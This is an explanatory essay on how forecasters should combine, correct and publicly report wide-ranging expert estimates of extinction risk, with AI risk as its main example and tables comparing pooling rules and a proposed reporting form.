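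One reply is that scientists have erred in the other direction too, as Brysse and colleagues acknowledged. In its first report, in 1990, the climate panel projected warming of about 0.3°C per decade, which was more than actually occurred. Underestimates are also easy to find if one looks for them. If projections are unbiased, reality should turn out worse than expected about half the time, so a list of such cases is little evidence of bias unless someone has also counted the cases that turned out better.

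Even if climate assessments lean towards caution, estimates of existential risk needn't. AI researchers may fear ridicule for talking about extinction, but a specialist whose funding depends on the danger has less reason to play it down. A forecaster who suspects that a group is hiding its real opinion could compare what its members say publicly with what they say anonymously. The first stage of the tournament helps with this because people gave their forecasts privately. When an official body lags behind its own experts, as some did over masks in 2020, a private poll of those experts is a better guide to what they believe than the body's published advice.

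## What a range of estimates can and cannot tell a forecaster

A forecaster who can't decide which experts to follow might collect estimates from all of them, then keep only those from people who know the subject and have considered the opposing arguments. If her own estimate falls outside the range of those that remain, she should look for a mistake. If it falls inside, she learns less, because a range from one in a million to 50% includes almost anyone's estimate.

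### What earns an estimate a place

*Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk* explains that its author, a researcher, would be persuaded by someone who clearly has relevant expertise and has clearly considered the case against their own position. That person's opinion would count for more if they disagreed with their close associates. The researcher hardly changes their view when someone at Yudkowsky's own institute agrees with Yudkowsky. The researcher also looks for concessions, and many sceptics about AI risk seem to accept a lot of the claims that lead to the worrying conclusion. This is partly why the researcher's upper bound is as high as 95%.

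The estimates in a range also have to be for the same outcome. In a 2021 survey of 44 people working on long-term AI risk, the median respondent gave a 30% chance that AI systems with the wrong goals would make the future drastically less valuable than it could have been. Humanity could survive in such a future, so this 30% doesn't belong in the same range as someone else's 30% for extinction.

An estimate can be extreme and still belong in the range. If a forecaster dismissed everyone below 0.1% as unserious, her choice of whom to count would determine her answer. But she can ask someone who estimates the risk at one in a million for an argument strong enough to support so low a probability.

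### How wide the range is

The published results of the 2022 tournament include individual answers as well as medians. Among superforecasters, the highest estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest, excluding answers of exactly zero. The group's median was 0.38%, so half the answers lie between zero and 0.38%. On an ordinary percentage scale these answers look close together, though some differ by factors of thousands or millions.

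The full range depends only on the highest and lowest estimates, and it can only grow as more people answer. The range of the middle half is more stable. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor report in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a quarter of the tournament's AI experts gave estimates at or below 0.25% and a quarter at or above 12%. These figures differ by a factor of about 50, which is still a lot for people who had spent months on the question. The fifteen specialists in existential risk in general disagreed least, with estimates differing by one or two orders of magnitude. They may agree more because they know more or because they have read the same books.

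The two groups' forecasts differed by a larger factor for nearer dates. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was eight times the superforecasters' for extinction by 2100, and 200 times for extinction by 2030. The blogger titotal reports in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that short-term estimates among the AI experts ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

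Estimates of most quantities can't differ this much. Someone guessing the population of Tanzania knows it is well above ten thousand and below a few billion, so the guess can be wrong by at most about five orders of magnitude. A probability has no such lower limit, and past events don't supply one. ÓhÉigeartaigh points out in *Extinction of the human species* that human extinction would take something unprecedented or historically very rare. Estimates disagree even for asteroids, where scientists can count craters on the Moon. According to the technology site Stuff, Jean-Marc Salotti calculated the chance of an extinction-level impact in the next century at about 1 in 300 million, while Toby Ord put the risk of extinction by asteroid at 1 in a million.

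### Percentages and odds

Some of the spread may come from how people turn a feeling into a number. The tournament's organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates. When asked for percentages, the median graduate gave a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction from AI. In a follow-up, the organisers showed the same group examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI.

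titotal, who quotes these figures from the tournament's report, blames anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever number one has just met. In a well-known experiment, people who had seen a roulette wheel stop at a high number gave higher estimates of how many African countries belong to the United Nations. "1 in X" may remind people of lotteries. A percentage may keep them between 1 and 99, because few people ever use a figure like 0.00001%. At least one of the two sets of answers must be wrong by several orders of magnitude, and possibly both are.

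The follow-up changed the format and added the examples, so it can't show which change mattered. A commenter on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* suggested testing this by showing one group rare events in percentages and another group common events in odds, such as a 1-in-2 chance of tails. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when his team removed the rarest examples from the list, several respondents chose the lowest remaining probability. They may have meant "very unlikely", in which case neither 2% nor 1 in 30 million measures what they believe.

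Other surveys give different estimates. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation, describes earlier work in which Americans gave a median estimate of around 15% for the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, although the most common answer was about 1%. A forecaster who wanted to defer to the public would have to choose between 15%, 2% and 1 in 30 million.

It isn't clear how far the problem extends to experts. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect in the tournament because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A reader replied that a much smaller effect could still be enormous. If using odds lowered the superforecasters' answers by a factor of a thousand instead of a million, their median would go from about 1 in 260 to about 1 in 260,000. Karger's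 team had not yet tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters when he spoke to Rodriguez.

Examples of rare events can help as well as mislead. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the actual figure of around 1 in 50,000. The forecaster who puts extinction this century at 20% can do something similar by comparing it with rolling a six on a die, which is slightly less likely. If she can't accept that extinction is the more likely of the two, she doesn't really believe her estimate.

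### Combining five estimates

Suppose five people whose estimates deserve to be in the range put the risk of extinction at 0.1%, 1%, 3%, 10% and 50%. A forecaster who decides to defer to the group must still choose a rule for combining their estimates into one.

She could take the arithmetic mean (the ordinary average), the median (the middle value) or the geometric mean of odds. To calculate the geometric mean of odds, she converts each probability p into odds of p/(1 − p), multiplies the n odds together, takes the nth root, and converts the result back into a probability. Here the odds are about 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0309, 0.111 and 1. The fifth root of their product is 0.0322, which corresponds to a probability of 3.1%.

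The table shows what happens to each result when one person becomes more extreme.

| Rule | The five estimates | 0.1% becomes one in a million | 50% becomes 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 12.8% | 12.8% | 22.6% |
| Median | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.1% | 0.8% | 7.5% |

The arithmetic mean is correct if the forecaster thinks that exactly one of the five people has the right probability and she has no idea which one. She then gives each a one-fifth chance of being right, which makes her own probability 12.8%. But the 50% estimate contributes ten of those 12.8 percentage points, and the mean is higher than each of the other four estimates.

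The arithmetic mean also depends on when she calculates it. Suppose everyone learns something that multiplies the odds of extinction by five. If the five people revise their estimates and she then averages them, she gets 27.5%. If she averages the original estimates and then revises the average, she gets 42.4%. The order doesn't matter for the median, which gives 13.4%, or for the geometric mean of odds, which gives 13.9%.

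Nobody can move the median by exaggerating, and an answer of zero affects it no more than any other low answer. But it can jump when opinion splits into two camps. If three people say 20% and two say 0.1%, the median is 20%. If one of the three switches to 0.1%, the median drops to 0.1%, although the other four have not changed their estimates.

The case for the geometric mean of odds depends on what sort of mistakes people make. Many estimates of existential risk come from multiplying several uncertain quantities. titotal notes that independent errors in such a calculation tend to produce a lognormal distribution, with answers spread over many orders of magnitude. An estimate is then about as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. If the right answer is 1% and two people say 0.1% and 10%, the arithmetic mean is about 5% and the geometric mean of odds is very close to 1%.

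Taking the geometric mean of the odds ensures that the probabilities of extinction and survival add up to 100%. If the forecaster instead took the geometric mean of the five probabilities, she would get 2.7% for extinction and 84.5% for survival, which add up to only 87%.

The weakness of this rule is that one very low estimate can control the result. A single zero makes the result zero, whatever the other estimates are. Some superforecasters in the tournament did answer zero, so anyone who applies the rule to their forecasts has to delete those answers or replace them with an invented small number, and the choice affects the result.

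Karger's advice about comparing estimates also applies to the choice of rule. He told Rodriguez and Harris that ratios matter when someone multiplies a probability by the damage a disaster would do, because a 3% risk then implies ten times the expected loss that a 0.3% risk does. Percentage points matter more to a government that wants to keep a risk below 5%. In the example, the arithmetic mean is above that limit and the other two results are below it. The forecaster should calculate all three and, if they differ, find out whose estimate causes the difference and examine that person's argument.

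### When the argument for a tiny probability may be wrong

The person who says one in a million may have a good argument, but even good arguments sometimes fail. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how much this matters. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the argument is sound. If a safety report calculates a risk of one in a billion, that figure is P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. The probability that the reader needs is

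P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The chance that the argument is sound and the catastrophe happens anyway is just under one in a billion, while the chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is one in a million. The total risk is therefore just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

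It may be too optimistic to assume that only one argument in a thousand is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of biomedical publishing, which suggests that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many serious mistakes never lead to a retraction. The studies they cite also imply that about 1–2% of doses given in hospitals are wrong, even though such an error can kill a patient.

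An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because physicists didn't yet know that radioactivity heats it. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb understood the relevant physics, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the explosion was 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they expected. In 1999, NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

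Particle colliders provide the main example. Before one opened at Brookhaven in New York, some physicists worried that it might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more of the same. An influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps. If each had a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere was about 0.3%. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap. The argument had treated the survival of the Earth and other bodies as evidence of safety, without considering that nobody could have observed a disaster that destroyed their own planet. Their corrected estimate was even lower, under one in a trillion per year, so a flaw in a safety argument doesn't necessarily mean there is danger.

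According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. He may be right that the danger is negligible, but nobody can be confident enough in an argument to put its chance of being wrong anywhere near 10⁻⁴⁰.

Doubt about an argument can raise a very low estimate much more than it can lower it, because an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall. The same formula lowers very high estimates. If someone is 99% sure of extinction, but there is a 10% chance that their argument fails and only a 10% risk of extinction if it does, their estimate should be about 90%.

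Another objection is that no argument could make a risk acceptable, since any argument might fail. Ord and colleagues answer that several independent arguments can greatly reduce the doubt. For example, physicists argued that any tiny black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider would evaporate. They also argued that stable ones would be harmless unless they could lose their electric charge, which seemed unlikely, and that observations of stars ruled out any that would consume the Earth quickly. If three such arguments each had an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million.

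Forecasts about society rarely have even one very strong argument behind them. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. As titotal recounts, Silver had divided the contest into six stages and given Trump a 50% chance of getting through each, which multiplies to 1.6%. But a candidate who survives one stage is more likely to survive the next. If Trump's chances had been 50% at the first stage and 80% at each of the other five, his overall chance would have been 16%.

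titotal also extends a statistical trend in the deaths from about 13,000 terrorist attacks until it reaches the whole human race, which gives a 3-in-a-billion chance that terrorists cause extinction in the next 50 years. He uses the calculation to show why such a number deserves little trust. The trend covers about three orders of magnitude in deaths, and reaching extinction requires seven more. If there is even a 10% chance that the line stops being a good guide, and a 1-in-10,000 risk of extinction in that case, the total risk is about 1 in 100,000.

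The formula changes the lowest of the five estimates most. Suppose the person who gives one in a million accepts a 10% chance that their argument is wrong, and would fall back on the group's median of 3% if it were. Their estimate rises to about 0.3%, while the same calculation would raise a panel's estimate of 0.5% only to 0.75%. If the forecaster uses the 0.3% in the geometric mean of odds, the result rises from 0.8% to 3.9%. This somewhat overstates the correction, because the 3% comes from other people in the group, whom the forecaster is now partly counting twice.

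The weak point is P(X | not A), which people can easily set too high. titotal imagines a friend, Ed, who knows little about volcanoes. When asked how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to have a huge eruption in the next 50 years, Ed thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that it won't, so he says 5%. That is about 700 times the scientific figure of roughly 1 in 14,000. Ed's ignorance was a reason to doubt any particular small number, but most imaginable disasters don't happen in any given 50 years.

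### A middle value, an interval or no number

When the range stays wide even after these corrections, the forecaster can adopt a value in the middle. That value lets her compare risks and make decisions, but it may depend heavily on which pooling rule she chose, and anyone who sees only "3%" can't tell whether the five people agreed.

A forecaster could hold an imprecise credence, which is a range of probabilities, instead of a single probability. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and seen 500 heads would give a 50% chance of heads on the next toss. They might also say 50% for a coin that a stranger has just taken out of his pocket and may have tampered with, though they know far less about it. Imprecise credences let them express this difference by saying 50% for the first coin and 20% to 80% for the second.

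On existential risk, the intervals can become too wide to use. In *Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk*, the researcher gives a 0.1% to 95% chance of catastrophe if human-level AI arrives within 10 to 40 years, and a 5% to 95% chance that it arrives in that time. Multiplying the lower ends and then the upper ends gives a 0.005% to 90% chance that both happen. Evidence may not narrow such an interval much. A discovery that multiplied the odds of catastrophe by five would only move the 0.1% to 95% range to about 0.5% to 99%.

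A forecaster also needs a rule for turning an interval into a decision. If a 1% risk would be enough to make her change jobs, an interval of 0.1% to 10% doesn't settle whether she should. She could plan for the worst figure or use one near the middle, but either way she would be acting on a single number. *Effective altruism's implicit epistemology* raises another possibility, that people might favour projects about which they have sharper credences over speculative ones. They would then tend to pass over work on existential risk, however large the risk was.

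Lewis proposes giving one precise number and saying separately how resilient it is, meaning how far it would probably move with more evidence or thought. In one of his examples, he gives famine in South Sudan a 12% chance and would expect that figure to change by 6 percentage points if he spent another five hours on it. For the two coins, a forecaster would say 50% both times and add that ten tosses could change the second figure considerably but hardly affect the first. Lewis objects to rounding because it discards information. He cites research in which even mediocre forecasters became less accurate when researchers rounded their forecasts into seven categories. Rounding 12% to 10% also means that every later calculation uses a figure that is a sixth too low.

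Low resilience also suggests that more research could be worth paying for. But an estimate of extinction risk may stay the same for bad reasons. The sceptics in the tournament's follow-up project barely changed their estimates, perhaps because they had already heard the best arguments, or perhaps because no argument could have persuaded them. Lewis offers another measure, a prediction of what a better judge would say, which avoids part of this problem. The forecaster might report 5% and add that she expects the median of a new panel of superforecasters to fall between 0.1% and 8%. Other people could then check at least that prediction.

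### Whether governments should use these numbers

The remaining response is to decline to give a number. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasts of extinction from AI as an academic exercise, or as a help to companies, but they think governments shouldn't base policy on them. A government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification they could reasonably accept. They ask how a forecaster could justify an estimate to a sceptic, and find three ways:

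1. The forecaster could count similar past cases, as insurers do with car accidents. Extinction from AI has none. Past extinctions of animals and the industrial revolution tell us nothing, they argue, about whether people could lose control of a superintelligent machine.
2. The forecaster could calculate the risk from a well-tested theory. This works fairly well for asteroids, because the process is physical and scientists have observed thousands of small impacts. Nobody has such a theory of technological progress and government.
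3. The forecaster could point to a good record on other questions, but such a record can't reveal whether someone exaggerates rare dangers.

A thought experiment illustrates how hard it is to tell from track records which forecaster is better at estimating very small probabilities. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event they forecast, and those probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. One always reports the truth. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, even when the truth is one in a million. It would take about a trillion forecasts to have a 95% chance that the first forecaster gets the better Brier score. It would take about a hundred million with the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. The numbers are this large because only one event in a hundred has a probability below 1%, and the second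 forecaster scores only slightly worse on each of those.

The logarithmic score does penalize estimates that are too low, and a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad score. Narayanan and Kapoor think this encourages uncertain forecasters to choose the high end of their range. They also doubt that averaging forecasts helps, because forecasters may share biases. Even a 1% risk to billions of lives could appear to justify stopping AI development, so they conclude that governments should reject restrictions based on such figures and prefer policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

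None of the five people in the pooling example could prove to a sceptical voter that their number was right, but small probabilities are easier to test than the thought experiment suggests. Researchers already know how often lightning or a falling fridge kills somebody, so they can compare a forecast with the known rate instead of waiting for a trillion outcomes. Karger's team has begun work of this kind. It could show who estimates small probabilities well, though not whether that skill carries over to forecasts about AI.

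A government that ignores the estimates still has to decide whether to act, and officials often have to use imprecise and contested probabilities. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on when they warned against the launch. Suppose a ministry would normally pay $1 million to save a life, but refuses to spend $10 billion on a measure that would reduce the risk of extinction by a tenth. With eight billion lives at stake, its refusal makes sense only if the risk is below about 1 in 80,000. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the one-tenth reduction is as much a guess as the risk, which is true, but a decision not to spend the money also relies on guesses.

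Words would not necessarily be clearer than numbers, either. Karger mentions Lina Khan, as do Narayanan and Kapoor. Khan was head of the US Federal Trade Commission when she described herself as an optimist and put the chance of disaster from AI at about 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor think this shows that people can't interpret such figures, and would rather that experts expressed their concern in plain language. But if Khan had said only that she was optimistic, many listeners would have assumed she meant a chance far below 15% and not realized they had misunderstood her.

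A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. The reader was happy with policies that help if the risk is negligible, but thought governments should also ask whether those policies would be good enough if the risk were high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit people's freedom, but that principle is about when governments may use force and gives no information about how likely extinction is.

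An estimate of extinction risk can depend on the precautions the forecaster expects people to take, and a better estimate wouldn't remove this difficulty. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course for the Earth, people would probably try to deflect it. Someone who was sure they would succeed might put the risk of extinction near zero, but it would be a serious mistake to cancel the deflection mission because of that estimate. The problem is worse for AI forecasts, because companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making them useful, so nobody can say what would happen with no precautions at all. One forecaster might say 1% because he expects strict regulation, and another 10% because she expects none, even if they agree completely about how dangerous AI is. A minister couldn't use the average of their figures to decide whether to regulate.

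## Which estimate to state in public

Lewis wants the forecaster to believe something close to what the panel believes, but he thinks people should usually report their own impressions and keep their all-things-considered estimates mostly for private use. This is because others will try to combine the published figures, and if those figures already include other people's opinions, some opinions will count more than once.

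### Counting the same opinion twice

In Lewis's example of the tree, Adam's impression is 0.8 and Beatrice's is 0.4. Suppose a third peer, Charlie, looks at the tree and also thinks 0.4. The average of the three impressions is 0.53. But if Beatrice has already averaged her view with Adam's, she will announce 0.6. If Charlie takes that as her impression, he will average 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 and get 0.6, which gives Adam's impression one and a half times the weight it should have and Beatrice's only half.

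The error can persist however many people join. Suppose Charlie announces his 0.6, and a fourth peer averages her own impression of 0.4 with the three announcements. She also gets 0.6, as does everyone after her who starts from 0.4 and follows the same rule. By the hundredth person, the average of the impressions is 0.404, but the latest announcement is still 0.6 because Adam, by speaking first, has kept half the total weight.

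Charlie could correct the error if he knew that Beatrice had averaged two estimates, since 0.6 is halfway between 0.8 and 0.4. Published estimates of extinction risk rarely include that information.

The forecaster in the earlier example has an impression of 20%, which she lowers to 2% after taking into account the nineteen panellists who each say 0.5%. If she publishes only the 2%, someone who averages all twenty figures will get about 0.6%, instead of the 1.5% they would get using her impression. The average could also mislead if eighteen of the panellists copied the first, because there would really be only two opinions, with an average of about 10%. This is why it was useful that the participants in the 2022 tournament made their first forecasts alone.

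### How a group can settle on the wrong answer

Copying does more damage when people announce verdicts instead of probabilities. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes people who choose in turn between two options, each seeing what those before them chose. An information cascade begins when someone does best by copying the earlier choices, whatever their own evidence shows.

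Suppose scientists are deciding whether a laboratory technique is dangerous, and both answers start out equally likely. Each scientist in turn runs a private test that is right two times in three, then announces "dangerous" or "safe". They hear the earlier announcements but not the test results.

1. The first scientist announces what her test showed.
2. If the second scientist's test agrees with her announcement, he repeats it. If it disagrees, the two tests cancel out and he tosses a coin.
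3. If the first two have both said "safe", the third says "safe" too, even if her own test showed danger. The second scientist probably had a "safe" result, though he may have tossed a coin, so the chance that the technique is safe is still 5/9.
4. The fourth scientist knows that the third would have said "safe" in any case, and learns nothing from her. He is in the position she was in, so he copies as well, and so does everyone after him.
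5. If the first two disagree, their tests must have given opposite results. The third scientist ignores both and the process starts again.

The first two announcements are both right with probability 2/3 × (2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 5/9, and both wrong with probability 1/3 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 2/9. In the remaining 2/9 of cases they disagree, and the next pair faces the same odds. The ratio of right to wrong cascades is therefore 5 to 2, so the group settles on the wrong answer about 29% of the time.

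A scientist working alone would be wrong 33% of the time, and the hundredth scientist in the line does only slightly better, because almost all of the earlier test results stayed private. If 101 scientists had published their results and gone with the majority, they would have been wrong less than 0.1% of the time.

The order in which people speak matters too. If everyone knows that the first scientist's test is slightly better than the others', the second scientist always copies her. The whole group then relies on one test and is wrong about a third of the time. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, mention an old remedy. According to the Talmud, junior judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted first so that they couldn't copy the senior ones.

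Their review also describes how people who overrate their own evidence can help everyone else. If the second scientist always announces his own result instead of tossing a coin, the group's chance of ending up right rises from 71% to 76%. He is no more likely to be right, but the third scientist learns what the second scientist's test showed. If the custom were to report one's own result, he wouldn't need to be overconfident to do so.

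Cascades in the model are fragile because everyone knows that the agreement rests on little evidence. One new public test can be enough to make people use their own results again. Laboratory subjects also copy less reliably than the theory predicts. When experimenters put 40 players in a row, a cascade formed and lasted in only 8 of 116 sequences. But the problem also occurs outside models and laboratories. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite evidence that patients refuse good kidneys for transplant because earlier patients in the queue refused them.

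Forecasters can partly avoid this problem by stating probabilities. Even all-things-considered estimates reveal each person's evidence if they are precise and listeners know who had heard whom. If the first scientist says there is a 67% chance that the technique is safe, the second raises it to 80%, and the third brings it back down to 67%, everyone can see that the third had a "dangerous" result. In discussions of existential risk, however, listeners seldom know who had heard whom, and many people express their views coarsely, by signing a statement, calling the danger negligible or rounding to 10%.

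Election pollsters herd even though they publish exact figures. If two candidates are level, more than half of honest polls of 800 people should show one of them ahead by over two points, just by chance. When nearly all the final polls show a closer race than that, some pollsters have probably adjusted or withheld their results. Just before the 2015 British general election, the firm Survation found a six-point Conservative lead but didn't publish it, because other polls showed the main parties almost level. The Conservatives won by about six and a half points. Moving an odd result towards the average usually makes that poll more accurate, but it deprives anyone who averages the polls of a piece of evidence.

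### Why a second opinion should be a separate one

A patient who asks for a second opinion wants the new doctor's own reading of the symptoms and test results, not to hear that the first doctor is probably right. The philosopher Finnur Dellsén uses this case in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* to separate what an expert believes from what she states as her expert judgement. The second doctor may privately put a lot of trust in the first doctor's diagnosis, but she should set that trust aside when she gives her own.

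For example, suppose a patient is equally likely to have a disease or not, and each doctor's judgement is right two times in three. If both doctors say she has it, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that she has it is 80%. If the second doctor merely repeats the first doctor's diagnosis, the chance is 67%, the same as after the first appointment. The second doctor is right equally often either way, but the patient is worse off if the doctor copies.

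Dellsén also offers a general proof. He measures how dependent a group of experts is by

P(all of them accept the claim) / product of their separate probabilities of accepting it.

This is 2 for the doctors when one copies the other, and about 1.1 when they judge separately. He then compares two groups whose members are individually just as likely to accept a claim, and assumes that the groups are equally likely to agree on the claim if it is true. It follows that agreement is better evidence when it comes from the less dependent group.

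The proof depends mostly on the last assumption. The more dependent group agrees more often overall, so if it doesn't agree more often on true claims, it must agree more often on false ones. If Dellsén had instead assumed that the two groups were equally likely to agree on a *false* claim, the result would have been reversed. So independence doesn't guarantee reliability by itself. The second doctor is useful because she might notice something the first one missed, and she would be less useful if both had learned from the same faulty textbook.

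Dellsén allows experts to talk to each other, since a doctor can still think for herself after a colleague points out a shadow on an X-ray. He accepts that independence may delay agreement, and that the delay could sometimes outweigh the benefit. In later work, he calls his argument for thinking for oneself altruistic because the benefit goes to those who rely on the experts' agreement. He limits the argument to people whom others might consult on the question.

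This fits well with Lewis's advice, and neither requires the forecaster to believe her own impression. Lewis quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who calls himself a "worker ant" nudging his profession towards the truth. Sumner tries to reach conclusions independently of the consensus, though he sees no objective reason to favour his view over that of a rival such as Paul Krugman.

### When the audience wants a verdict

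The patient presumably also wants to know whether to have the operation. If the second doctor recommends it based on her own reading, without mentioning that she thinks the first doctor's advice against it is more likely to be right, her answer is useful as evidence but dangerous to follow.

Most people who hear an estimate of extinction risk have no other estimates to average it with, and they assume that a speaker who says "the chance is 20%" believes it. If a forecaster who believes the chance is 2% says this to a minister, she misleads the minister by a factor of ten. The minister might then spend ten times as much as the forecaster thinks sensible. Listeners are less likely to check an estimate from a forecaster with more authority, so she has a stronger duty to be clear.

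She could honestly say "my own reasoning gives 20%", but a journalist may report only the 20%. Reporters choosing among several figures also have a reason to pick the most striking. Impressions usually vary more than all-things-considered estimates, so if forecasters normally publish their impressions, reporters will have more extreme numbers to choose from.

A bold figure could also start a cascade. If a famous scientist announces 50% before other people have thought about the question, some will adopt her figure and others will anchor on it, and their later estimates will look like independent support. But the same would happen if she deferred to a complacent profession and announced 0.5%. The risk of a cascade is therefore a reason for her to let others write down their estimates before she speaks, as the judges of the Sanhedrin did, but not a reason to prefer a lower number.

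These objections seem right about newspapers and ministries, and Lewis's advice seems right about surveys and discussions among forecasters. A forecaster who has time to state only one figure should therefore give her impression to a listener who will combine it with other estimates, and her all-things-considered estimate to one who will act on it alone. A forecaster who doesn't know who is listening should give both.

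### Hinton's two figures

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has publicly given both his own estimate and one that accounts for other people's views. In a 2024 video, he put the existential threat from AI at more than 50%, and said he doesn't usually say so because other people think it is lower. He said a plausible figure that took into account "the opinions of everybody I know" would be 10 to 20%.

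His own impression is therefore several times the figure he usually gives in public, and he explained why, but few people who come across his estimates will learn this. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, quotes his "more than 50 percent" but omits the rest of the remark. *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, from the Queensland University of Technology, gives a 10–20% chance of human extinction within three decades and doesn't mention that his personal figure is higher. *Are we creating alien beings?*, Digital Watch's report on one of his talks, gives a 20% chance of catastrophic outcomes within 20 years.

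Someone could easily conclude from these pages that Hinton keeps changing his mind. Someone collecting estimates might make a worse mistake by averaging his 10–20% with his colleagues' estimates, which it already takes into account. The 50% would be better for that average, but a reader who wants to know what one eminent scientist believes would do better with the 10–20%, because Hinton offered it as the figure that allows for disagreement.

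Even in his full remark, Hinton didn't explain whom he meant by "everybody I know" or how much weight he gave their views. He could have meant a dozen close colleagues or most of the leading researchers in his field. People's acquaintances are also not a random sample. If most of Hinton's acquaintances were more worried than the average AI researcher, someone who deferred to researchers in general would arrive at an estimate below 10–20%.

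Few of the other scientists on the book's website make clear which kind of estimate they are giving. The scientists also estimate different things. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, and a 46% chance that humanity has irreversibly damaged its future by then. Including both numbers in an average "chance of doom" would count him twice.

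### Stating near-certainty

Yudkowsky and Soares titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is superhuman AI, and the title expresses no doubt that building it would kill everyone. Writers who believe this would mislead people by pretending to be less sure. Yudkowsky also rejects the kind of modesty that explains the gap between Hinton's two figures, so his own impression and his all-things-considered estimate are presumably close.

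If an estimate makes no allowance for experts who disagree, that is worth telling readers, since someone who sees "near-certain" without an explanation may assume that it already allows for all of them. A reader who thinks those experts deserve weight still has to make the whole adjustment. Some people who take the danger seriously, such as Richard Ngo in 2022, have thought Yudkowsky too confident.

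The title is also easy to misquote, because it states what would happen *if* somebody builds such an AI. Suppose a reader thinks such an AI would have a 95% chance of killing everyone, but that there is a 40% chance that governments prevent anyone from building it. That reader should put the chance of extinction from this cause at 0.6 × 95%, or 57%. The book's website gives a similar reason for objecting to single figures. A person may give a high probability because they think the world can't prevent a catastrophe, or because they think it can but won't. If the public mistakes the second opinion for the first, people may give up on prevention, and the forecast could help cause the disaster.

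Second-hand figures are also a problem. In the video, Hinton put Yudkowsky's confidence at 99.999%, but a note on the website denies this and calls such confidence "insane". The difference between 99% and 99.999% matters a great deal to someone who pools estimates by taking the geometric mean of the odds. Combining 99% with a sceptic's 0.5% gives 41%, whereas combining 99.999% with the same 0.5% gives 96%.

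The same website describes even a 5% chance that AI kills everyone as cause for extreme alarm and far more than enough to justify shutting down the whole field. By that standard, the case for a shutdown doesn't depend on near-certainty, though campaigners might argue that a hedged warning would be ignored. A writer could state the near-certainty as a personal conclusion and add that readers who think it much too high should still support the policy. This would lose fewer of the readers put off by the confidence.

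### A form for reporting both estimates

The forecaster can avoid most of these misunderstandings by publishing her impression, her all-things-considered estimate and a note of whose views she counted. She should also state exactly what she is forecasting and what precautions she assumes.

| What to report | The forecaster's entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Will humans be extinct by 2100, from any cause? |
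| Precautions assumed | Governments do about as much to prevent it as they do now |
| Own impression | 20%, written down before she saw the panel's figures |
| All-things-considered estimate | 2% |
| Whose views she counted | Nineteen panellists with good forecasting records, each at 0.5% |
| Weights | 8% for her own impression and 92% for the panel, because she used some material that they hadn't seen |
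| Views she left out | A colleague at 30%, because he took much of his estimate from her drafts |

If she has only a moment on the radio, she can say, "I believe the risk is about 2%. My own research points to 20%, but good forecasters who have looked at it think it's far lower."

The form lets different readers use different parts of her work. Someone averaging many people's impressions can use the 20%, and a minister who trusts her judgement can use the 2%. A reader who thinks she was too modest can change the weights. Giving her impression a weight of 22%, for example, produces an estimate of about 5%. A reader who thinks the colleague should have been included can add him back to the calculation.

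Recording her impression before looking at the panel's figures makes it harder for her to adjust it later without noticing.

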